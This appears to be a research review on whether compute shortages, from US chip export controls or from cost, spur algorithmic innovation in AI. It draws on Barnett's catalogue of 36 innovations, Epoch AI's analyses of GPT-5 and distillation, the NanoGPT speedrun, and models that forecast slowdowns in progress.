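Whitfill recommends looking for an outside event that changes how much compute laboratories use without changing the quality of their algorithms. The American chip controls restricted Chinese developers' access to compute, but if scarcity spurs invention, they also changed the algorithms and cannot be used to correct the general estimates. The controls could still show the effect of scarcity, provided that nothing else set Chinese developers apart at the same time. That condition may not hold, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first controls, and the money and attention that followed did not reach every country equally.

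Open publication also complicates the comparison, because unrestricted rivals can adopt a method that DeepSeek's shortage inspired. The comparison would then show little difference even if scarcity had caused the invention. An experiment like Patel and Han's would avoid this problem. Researchers would train the published recipes of restricted and unrestricted laboratories from each year on the same data with the same compute, at several scales, and compare how fast each group's recipes improved. For now, the experiment would have to leave out most of the leading American developers, because they do not publish their recipes.

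## What compute limits would have blocked: 36 innovations

If the experiments behind compute-saving methods need a lot of compute, a limit on compute also slows the search for ways around the limit. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, first tried to measure how much they need. Barnett, who works at MIRI, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, including those carried over from earlier models in each series. Both models were among the best open models of their time, and their developers had described the training in detail.

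### The compute behind each innovation

For each innovation, Barnett estimated the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, then added up the results. The total for the Transformer therefore includes the test versions that its inventors trained to see which components mattered. Where the paper gave enough detail, Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips. For comparison, one H100 chip performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second.

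| Innovation | Year | Total operations (FLOP) | Hardware (trillion operations per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| ZeRO, which divides a training run's stored data among chips | 2019 | negligible | 50,000 |
| Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and data | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | unknown |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
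| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2,200 |
| FP8-LM, a method of 8-bit training | 2023 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 15,824 |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | unknown |

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these nine produce mathematically the same result as an older method, only faster, so checking their quality doesn't require training a whole model. Their inventors still needed plenty of hardware, because a scheme for coordinating many chips has to be tested on many chips.

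Among the other 27, the operations used grew 2.5-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold. Computation per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the experiments behind a typical innovation roughly doubled each year.

### What a cap would have left

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under a compute cap. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out about half, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. Barnett concluded that caps alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls would be unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough chips.

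The full catalogue supports the claim that most of these experiments were small. Eighteen of the 36 took less than 10²¹ FLOP, roughly what one H100 delivers in a month at 40 percent of its peak speed. Twenty-nine took less than 10²³ FLOP, which eight H100s would deliver in a year at the same rate. The 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3 were together about four times as fast as the largest set-up in the catalogue.

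Published papers leave out failed experiments, so the true compute totals are higher. Even if every innovation had taken ten times the reported compute, 14 of the 36 would still fall below 10²¹ FLOP, assuming that the innovations that needed negligible compute still did.

The publication dates are a more serious problem for Barnett's conclusion. A cap of 10²¹ FLOP would have allowed 15 of the 22 innovations published by the end of 2022, but only three of the 14 published in 2023 and 2024. All three are ways of spreading a training run over many chips. The cap would have blocked all five innovations that DeepSeek developed itself, including multi-head latent attention and its fine-grained experts.

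The result for hardware is weaker because Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Those missing include six of the seven that took more than 10²³ FLOP, so the estimated share that would fit on eight chips is probably too high. Because the two caps block different innovations, imposing both, at 10²¹ FLOP and eight H100s, would have allowed between 10 and 12 of the 36. Some of the loss would have been harmless, though, since a developer with eight chips has little use for methods that coordinate thousands.

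Counting also gives every innovation the same weight. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for most of the efficiency gained up to 2023. The Transformer needed one machine with eight chips of 2016 design, which is good evidence for Barnett's view, but the Chinchilla rule took over 2,000 times as many operations. As Forethought notes, large experiments also make the advantage of a scale-dependent innovation easier to see, so researchers under a cap could have built a Transformer but underrated it.

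The first paper on a method often doesn't persuade developers to use it in an expensive run. DeepSeek's trial of 8-bit training before V3 used about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice as much as all the experiments in the FP8-LM paper combined. Barnett acknowledges this gap and also notes that the catalogue omits the secret methods of leading companies and everything after pre-training, such as the reinforcement learning behind R1.

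However, Barnett expects the count to overstate what a cap would block, because researchers under a cap could run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. Barnett also writes that "scarcity breeds creativity" and finds it plausible that strict caps would shift research towards innovations that take less compute to develop and are more useful in small systems. Barnett cannot test this idea, known as the induced-innovation hypothesis, because the data come from years when the leading laboratories had plenty of compute.

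If past growth continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP (excluding innovations that use negligible compute) and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett accepts that caps at those levels may slow progress. The proposed international agreement would also limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP.

Barnett's figures show that a small laboratory could have made any one of many innovations, but they don't measure how many ideas it could have tried in a year.

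### How much research depends on compute

Companies' spending suggests that they consider experiments very valuable. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), which had to publish their accounts when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimated the share of each company's research and development compute spending that went to training its released models.

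| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (year to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (year to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on trial runs, basic research, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Heavy spending on experiments isn't limited to companies as large as OpenAI, since two companies with a small fraction of its budget also spent more than three quarters of their R&D compute budgets on things other than final runs. These are shares of spending, and experiments use chips less fully than long training runs do, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of actual operations.

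A laboratory short of compute could try to make up for it with more or better researchers, who might choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it for AI research. They combine research compute *K* and researchers *L* into a single amount of research effort *F*:

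*F* = [ *γK*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) ]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

Here *γ* sets the relative importance of compute. When *σ* is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory can keep raising its research effort by adding only one of them. When *σ* is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one eventually limits how much the other can add. When *σ* is 0, the laboratory needs them in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries.

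The estimated effect of losing nine tenths of a laboratory's research compute depends enormously on the choice of *σ*. The table assumes that compute made up two thirds of the laboratory's research costs before the loss, which is near the middle of the 59 to 75 percent range that Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess for leading companies.

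| *σ* | Research effort left with the same staff | Staff needed to restore it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.58 | 32% | 4.5 times as many |
| 1 | 22% | 100 times as many |
| 0 | 10% | no number is enough |

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost, its compute per researcher should rise by *σ* percent whenever pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. With pay written as *w* and the price of compute as *r*, this gives a straight line with slope *σ*:

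ln(*K*/*L*) = *σ* ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

The slope, which estimates *σ*, was 2.58, making compute and researchers close substitutes. In a second version of the model, research depends on the number of experiments that can be run near the size of the company's largest models. This number is research compute divided by training compute, and the equation gains a term for training compute. The estimate of *σ* fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so experiments and researchers would be needed in nearly fixed proportions.

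Both versions start from the fact that companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. In the first version, a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so the shift looks like companies replacing researchers with compute. The second version uses the cost of one experiment near the size of the largest models, which grew so fast that this cost rose faster than pay. Companies were then spending a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, and they would do that only if they could not easily use researchers instead.

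The data are too poor to settle which version is right. There are just 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant by construction, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile. It drops to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently, which would make the inputs complements instead of substitutes, although Whitfill and Wu describe the estimate as holding up in every check.

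The second version also implies that if a shortage shrinks a laboratory's experiments and final models by the same factor, the laboratory can still run as many experiments near the size of its largest model as before. It could then keep improving small models at nearly the old pace while knowing less and less about very large ones.

Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment that would avoid these problems by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they invent. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed compute for experiments as only a possible bottleneck.

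### Inventing and copying with a tenth of the compute

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether compute-poor laboratories could keep up with the leaders by being more efficient. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch AI later put Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. To catch up, a compute-poor laboratory needs efficiency gains that its rivals do not share.

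Laboratories short of compute might invent more algorithmic improvements. They employ excellent researchers, as DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention and GRPO show. The shortage also pushes them to try risky ideas that would save a lot of compute if they worked. A company with a far larger training run loses far more money when an untested idea fails, so it may prefer methods it already trusts.

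Epoch AI nevertheless thinks laboratories with more compute probably invent faster. They can run more experiments, and they gain more from scale-dependent innovations. They also pay better, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google produced the Transformer and OpenAI produced the first reasoning model, and both companies have abundant compute.

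That last point is weaker than it seems, because a company with plenty of compute can still make a discovery using very little of it, as Barnett's figure for the Transformer shows. Epoch AI acknowledges this possibility in a footnote but still considers it significant that the discoveries came from compute-rich companies. Those companies also had more money and more researchers, so their record doesn't show how much of their success was due to compute.

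Copying an innovation takes fewer resources than inventing it, and sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for others to reproduce it. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a rival within seven months from a rough description of the design. The rival used perhaps half the training compute and scored 80.3 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2.

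But even a developer that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own copy, and the leader would move on meanwhile. Rich laboratories copy too, especially from competitors who publish their models and methods. Epoch AI also cites an economic estimate that when other firms in a field raise their research spending by 10 percent, a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent. That benefit is real but too small to make up for losing nine tenths of a compute budget.

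If copying removed the need for experiments, followers should spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. Denain and Wu found only weak evidence of this. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was about the same as OpenAI's, and much of MiniMax's excess comes from an uncertain estimate for one video model. Without its video models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 percent.

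Epoch AI concludes that neither inventing nor copying is likely to close a tenfold gap, though distillation might narrow it severalfold. It acknowledges that its argument rests on scattered cases. The argument is about who leads, so a shortage could still make a laboratory invent more than it otherwise would, even if it never catches up.

### Chinese firms under American restrictions

Economists have studied whether export controls make the affected firms innovate more, but almost none of this work covers AI developers. The closest study is *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* by Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026). They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for terms related to saving compute, such as "quantization" and "low memory". After the controls of October 2022, China's output of such papers rose relative to the United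 States'.

This fits the induced-innovation hypothesis but does little to confirm it, and Jin and colleagues describe the pattern as an association. They compare numbers of papers, so a general boom in Chinese AI research, which they also report, would produce the same rise without any change of emphasis. Paper counts also don't show whether the methods worked.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has a much better design. It studies an older rule, the 2007 US restriction on exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then removed 18 of them. The study compares Chinese firms that had been importing the restricted goods with firms that had imported only goods in the 18 removed categories. If the two groups would otherwise have developed alike, any gap that opened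 after 2007 is the effect of the rule.

The affected firms' imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent relative to the comparison group, and other countries replaced only part of the loss. Their research spending rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Patents related to the restricted goods rose by 65.1 percent and other patents by 41.6 percent, so the firms did more than look for replacements. Sales fell by 3.4 percent.

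Patenting in the two groups had followed similar paths before 2007, which supports the comparison. But officials considered military relevance, the size of American exports and whether China could buy the goods elsewhere when they chose the 18 categories, so firms in the two groups may have differed in ways that mattered later. When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

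Studies of the Entity List, the blacklist of firms that American exporters may supply only with a licence, reach different conclusions. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared 182 blacklisted Chinese firms with similar unlisted firms and found that blacklisting reduced the number and quality of the listed firms' patents. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, so it reflects the loss of partners at least as much as the loss of components.

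Studies disagree about research spending, even though they cover overlapping years. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched firms on data from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in spending. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* examined listed companies from 2017 to 2022 and found that research spending and patents both rose, mainly in firms facing strong competition and high input costs. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that research intensity rose by 16.58 percent in the following year, partly because of government subsidies. Research intensity is usually spending relative to sales, so it can also rise when sales fall. Timing may explain some of the disagreement. Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, found that the controls harmed innovation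 at first but later pushed firms to do more of their own research.

Even the strong result for 2007 may not apply to AI developers. A manufacturer that lost an imported component could still use its laboratories to design a substitute, but an AI developer that loses chips also loses the equipment it uses to test ideas. Chinese chipmakers are a closer parallel. Liu and colleagues found that domestic suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in the restricted technologies, from a very low starting point, with no significant rise in their other patents. This suggests the controls are more likely to induce invention in Chinese chips than in the algorithms that run on them.

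## When money limits compute: GPT-5 and forecasts of a slowdown

Most developers are short of compute because of its cost, regardless of legal restrictions. Under the induced-innovation hypothesis, a high price and a ban should have similar effects, since both make an input scarce. But a company that is short of money has more ways to cope with the shortage without developing new methods. It can still buy any chip on the market, move its compute to its most profitable use, and raise more money if the results are good. A company under export controls may be unable to get the chips at any price, and good results do not lift the restriction.

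### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Until GPT-5, each whole-numbered GPT model had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train either model, and Epoch AI gave no number for GPT-5.

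Epoch AI's estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute conflict. Its table of large models lists 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently inferred from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, it estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, which comes to between 9 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30 to 40 percent of peak speed.

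Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI found a better use for its compute. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much on pre-training as on post-training, the later stages that turn a model into a useful assistant. Reasoning methods then made post-training much more productive, with a roughly tenfold gain. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. These sums are not estimates of what OpenAI paid. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 cost a little less than Grok 4, on which xAI spent about $500 million.

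OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5 and would probably have got an even better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the post-training data. Experiments take longer on a larger model, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model.

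GPT-5 is weak evidence that compute scarcity produces new methods. OpenAI had released o1 before GPT-4.5, so the efficient method already existed when the company chose a smaller training run for GPT-5. OpenAI's total compute wasn't shrinking either. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of the company's projections, that its spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

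Epoch AI also expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, the two would be equal after eight months, and tripling reasoning compute would then cost about as much as tripling the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless developers ran short of good data or of tasks for reinforcement learning.

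OpenAI's later disclosures fit the prediction. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) states that GPT-5.5 is not a modification of an earlier model, which implies a new pre-training run. In September 2026 the company released GPT-6 Astra and called it the product of its largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that it was the company's first run on that many chips, but would not discuss the model's design. There is still no figure in FLOP, but if the chips were at least as fast as H100s and ran for 90 days at 30 percent of peak, the total would be at least 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

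### A contest with eight chips

OpenAI's budget was never small. The best-documented work on a small, fixed budget comes from a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants use eight H100s to train a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and the fastest to reach a set prediction error (a loss of 3.28) wins. The contest started from code that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2024, which took 45 minutes. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026. Each record includes the changed code and a description, so anyone can see what produced the gain.

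| Date | Record time |
| --- | --- |
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 1 minute 26 seconds |
| June 2026 | 77 seconds |

The June time is from Wang (2026), and later entrants may have beaten it.

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists many of the methods. Some change the model, for example by encoding each token's position differently or adding connections that skip layers. Others reduce the arithmetic by using 8-bit numbers in the last layer, or by limiting attention to a short stretch of text at first and lengthening it as training proceeds. Entrants also replaced the rule for updating the parameters with a new one, Muon, which evens out the size of the changes in different directions.

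Most of this speed-up seems to come from doing less computation rather than from code that keeps the chips busier. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* had AI systems estimate the training FLOP behind each record, and found that the FLOP fell about as fast as the training time.

Entrants cut the time 15-fold in the first eight months but only about twofold in the next fourteen. Some of the early methods were already standard in larger models, so part of the early speedup came from catching up with them. Many of the improvements from the second half of 2025 had not appeared anywhere outside the contest, but they cut the time by far less.

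There is little evidence that the gains carry over to larger models. METR warns that training 124 million parameters probably looks very different from training more than 100 billion with a mixture-of-experts design. Karpathy tested a modest increase in size. In a January 2026 note quoted by Willison (2026), he reported matching the full-sized GPT-2, which has about twelve times as many parameters as the contest's model, in three hours for $73, using many improvements from the contest. OpenAI's original run in 2019 cost about $43,000. The cost therefore fell 600-fold, or 2.5× a year, partly because hardware became cheaper. At a much larger scale, the Chinese developer Moonshot used a modified version of Muon in 2025 to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

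The contest limits the size of each run but not the search for methods. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) describes giving two AI agents a related task, in which they could change only the update rule and a few settings. Over two weeks, the agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 chip-hours on H200s. They reduced the number of training steps by 2 percent, from 2,990 to 2,930. A laboratory with only eight H100s would have needed about ten weeks to supply that many chip-hours.

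The contest also has no comparison group. Entrants found savings because the rules rewarded nothing else, and a well-supplied laboratory that offered the same reward might have found them as quickly. The contest does show that people can make large efficiency gains within a tight limit per run if trials are cheap and everyone shares results.

### When efficiency depends on compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the opposite possibility, in which less compute also slows progress in methods. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes successfully half the time. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

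The model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute *AC*, where *C* is training compute and *A* the efficiency of the methods:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

The second describes how methods improve, given the compute *E* that a developer spends on experiments:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) *E*^*λ*

Here *λ* is the return to more experiments, and a positive *β* means that new ideas get harder to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. If *E* stays constant while *A* rises, this ratio falls and progress slows. Growth is steady only when the top and bottom of the ratio rise at the same rate, which requires

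growth of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth of *E*

Efficiency can thus keep improving at a constant rate only if experimental compute keeps growing. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that experiments and final training runs take fixed shares of a developer's research compute. If *g* is the growth rate of that total, and *ε* the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1 percent more training compute, then

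growth of *Y* = *ε* (1 + *λ*/*β*) *g*

If *ε* stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. (All these growth rates are logarithmic, so halving a growth of 4× a year gives 2×.)

To test whether *ε* is constant, they used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the models within each family share a training recipe but differ in compute. If *ε* is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 90.6 percent of the variation within the families, and 94.9 percent after they corrected for training runs that balanced parameters and data poorly. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8. They inferred most of the time horizons from other tests, and measured Llama's directly but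 less carefully than METR usually does.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, as reported by The Information, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Agents would then reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80 percent success rate seven years later than they would without the slowdown. Harder goals would be delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

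Whitfill and colleagues raise several objections themselves. The second equation leaves out researchers, whose numbers could keep growing. When they added staff, with two thirds of the weight in research, halving compute growth cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent. There is also some evidence in the data that returns to compute may diminish at the top end. Allowing for this lengthens the delays; for week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability, the delay grows from two years to seven. The model also assumes that AI systems won't take over the research and improve methods quickly without more chips.

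A more basic weakness is that the test on Llama and Qwen covers only the first equation. It shows what more compute does when methods stay fixed, but not whether methods improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly. For that, the model relies on the assumption that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. Compute and time horizon both grew steadily up to 2025, but they would also have done so if methods had been improving steadily for reasons unrelated to compute.

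GPT-5 is also an exception to the assumption that final training runs take a fixed share of research compute, since OpenAI's final run shrank while its research budget grew. However, moving compute from final runs to experiments would do little to offset a real slowdown, because experiments and other research already use about nine tenths of OpenAI's research compute. Giving up final runs altogether would increase the compute available for that work by only about a ninth.

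The model also leaves out the possibility that researchers turn to compute-saving methods when compute becomes scarce, so it cannot test the induced-innovation hypothesis. It describes what happens if the hypothesis is false and experiments are the bottleneck.

### Five times, two times

No such slowdown is visible yet. Training compute for leading language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI also found that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. But the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5× a year, down from about 6× in 2023. If training compute kept growing 5× a year and the computing power sold grew 2.5×, the largest runs would need twice as large a share of new chips each year, which cannot continue for long. About a third of the growth in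 training compute since 2018 came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI notes that overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

Suppose that training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3×, so that effective compute grows 15×. Now suppose that growth in training compute drops to 2× a year. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving at its recent rate of about 1.49× a year, training budgets would then grow by about a third annually instead of 3.5×.

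If methods keep improving at 3×, effective compute grows 2 × 3 = 6× a year. If they slow in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the efficiency gain shrinks by the same factor as compute growth on a logarithmic scale:

3^(ln 2 / ln 5) = 3^0.43 ≈ 1.6

Effective compute then grows 2 × 1.6 = 3.2× a year. To restore the original 15×, efficiency would have to improve 15 / 2 = 7.5× a year.

| Case | Training compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Years until a capability takes a hundredth of the compute |
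| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the slowdown | 5× | 3× | 15× | 4.2 |
| Efficiency unaffected | 2× | 3× | 6× | 4.2 |
| Efficiency slows in proportion | 2× | 1.6× | 3.2× | 9.7 |
| Efficiency makes up the loss | 2× | 7.5× | 15× | 2.3 |

A strong version of induced innovation would require the last case, in which scarcity raises the logarithmic rate of improvement by about 83 percent even though each laboratory can run fewer experiments than it had planned. Neither GPT-5 nor the contest comes close to showing such an increase. But 7.5× is within the wide range of current estimates of algorithmic progress, so a regulator could not rule it out from the record alone.

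A regulator who judges progress by spending would be about right only if algorithmic efficiency growth slows in proportion to compute growth. In that case, compute thresholds would also last more than twice as long. If efficiency growth is unaffected, the regulator would overestimate the slowdown, because compute growth falls by 57 percent on a logarithmic scale but growth in effective compute falls by only 34 percent. Smaller developers would keep slipping under a fixed threshold as fast as before. If efficiency growth speeds up enough to offset the slower growth in compute, budgets would appear to level off while the most capable models improved at the old pace, and a threshold would need revising almost twice as often.

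Spending on final training runs is a particularly poor guide to whether an AI company is slowing down. In August 2025, anyone relying on it would have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down, even though the company was releasing a better model and spending more on research. Total research compute would have given the right signal, but companies rarely publish it.

Cluster size is easier to observe, but it sets only an upper limit on the size of a training run. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's each month, and expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 a month by the end of 2027. The owner could use such a site for one very large run, hundreds of experiments or serving customers, and could switch between these uses. Epoch AI noted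 in its analysis of GPT-5 that companies had kept building data centres while their training runs grew slowly. A developer that trains small models to save money can therefore return to large runs quickly, unlike one without access to the chips.

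## Distillation from stronger models and the 2026 crackdown

A developer short of compute can save some through distillation, which means training its model (the student) on the output of a stronger one (the teacher). Large developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. In 2026 American companies accused Chinese rivals of distilling American models without permission and on a huge scale. If the accusations are right, Chinese models needed little training compute partly because American companies had already used compute to train the models they learned from.

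### Learning from answers and from probabilities

The simplest way to distil a model is to have the teacher answer a large set of questions and train the student on the text. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If *q*(*y*ₜ) is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote at position *t*, training minimises

−Σₜ log *q*(*y*ₜ)

If the teacher also writes out its reasoning, the student learns the intermediate steps as well as the result.

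A developer can instead train the student on the teacher's full probabilities. Suppose the teacher is completing "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra 90 percent and Sydney 8 percent. One written answer would probably show only Canberra, while the full list also shows that Sydney is a tempting mistake. Training then minimises

−Σₜ Σᵥ *p*ₜ(*v*) log *q*ₜ(*v*)

where *p*ₜ(*v*) is the teacher's probability for token *v*. A written answer is a random draw from these probabilities, so training on enough answers aims at the same target with more noise. Using the full list takes less text, but the developer needs the teacher's parameters or a service that reveals its probabilities. Epoch AI notes that "distillation" originally meant only this method.

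The AI company Hugging Face released DistilBERT, an early success of distillation, in 2019. It was 40 percent smaller than Google's language model BERT and kept about 97 percent of BERT's score on a standard set of language tests. Its developers could train it on BERT's output probabilities because Google had published the model.

Both methods need far less compute than finding good answers by trial and error. R1-Zero learned little more from each of its 5.3 million answers than whether it was correct, while a student can learn from every token of an answer that is already good. DeepSeek distilled R1 with 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. For a student with 32 billion parameters, one pass through them takes

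6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁹ ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about an eighth of the estimated compute for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. At the price DeepSeek charged for R1's output, 4 billion tokens would cost a customer less than $9,000.

### How much compute distillation saves

DeepSeek trained four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on these examples. The compute figures below assume that each had been pre-trained on 18 trillion tokens, the number *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gives for the largest Qwen2.5 model.

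| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 7.6 × 10²³ | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

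Pre-training the largest student had taken about as much compute as pre-training R1, so distillation saved only the reasoning training. To measure the benefit of distillation, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek applied R1-Zero's reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had also distilled R1 into. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 47.0 percent on AIME after more than 10,000 steps, compared with 72.6 percent for the distilled version.

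The smaller students saved pre-training compute. The 14-billion-parameter student used less than half of V3's pre-training compute, yet matched its 59.1 percent on GPQA and far exceeded its 39.2 percent on AIME. The smallest student used about a twentieth of V3's pre-training compute and scored only 13 points below the teacher on MATH, a set of competition problems easier than AIME. But its AIME score was nearly two thirds lower than the teacher's, and its GPQA score was not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. DeepSeek had built the two smallest students on Qwen models specialised in mathematics, which helps explain why their MATH scores held up.

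Epoch AI compared the students with models trained without such a teacher. The saving in pre-training compute was severalfold on GPQA and several orders of magnitude on MATH. Epoch AI considers that difference suspicious and gives more weight to evidence from a wider range of tests. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. At equal size, that means a sixth of the pre-training compute. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit.

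Epoch AI describes OpenAI's "mini" models as distilled from larger ones. Judging by their speed, the mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the larger ones. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time, although the mini models do much worse on some tests.

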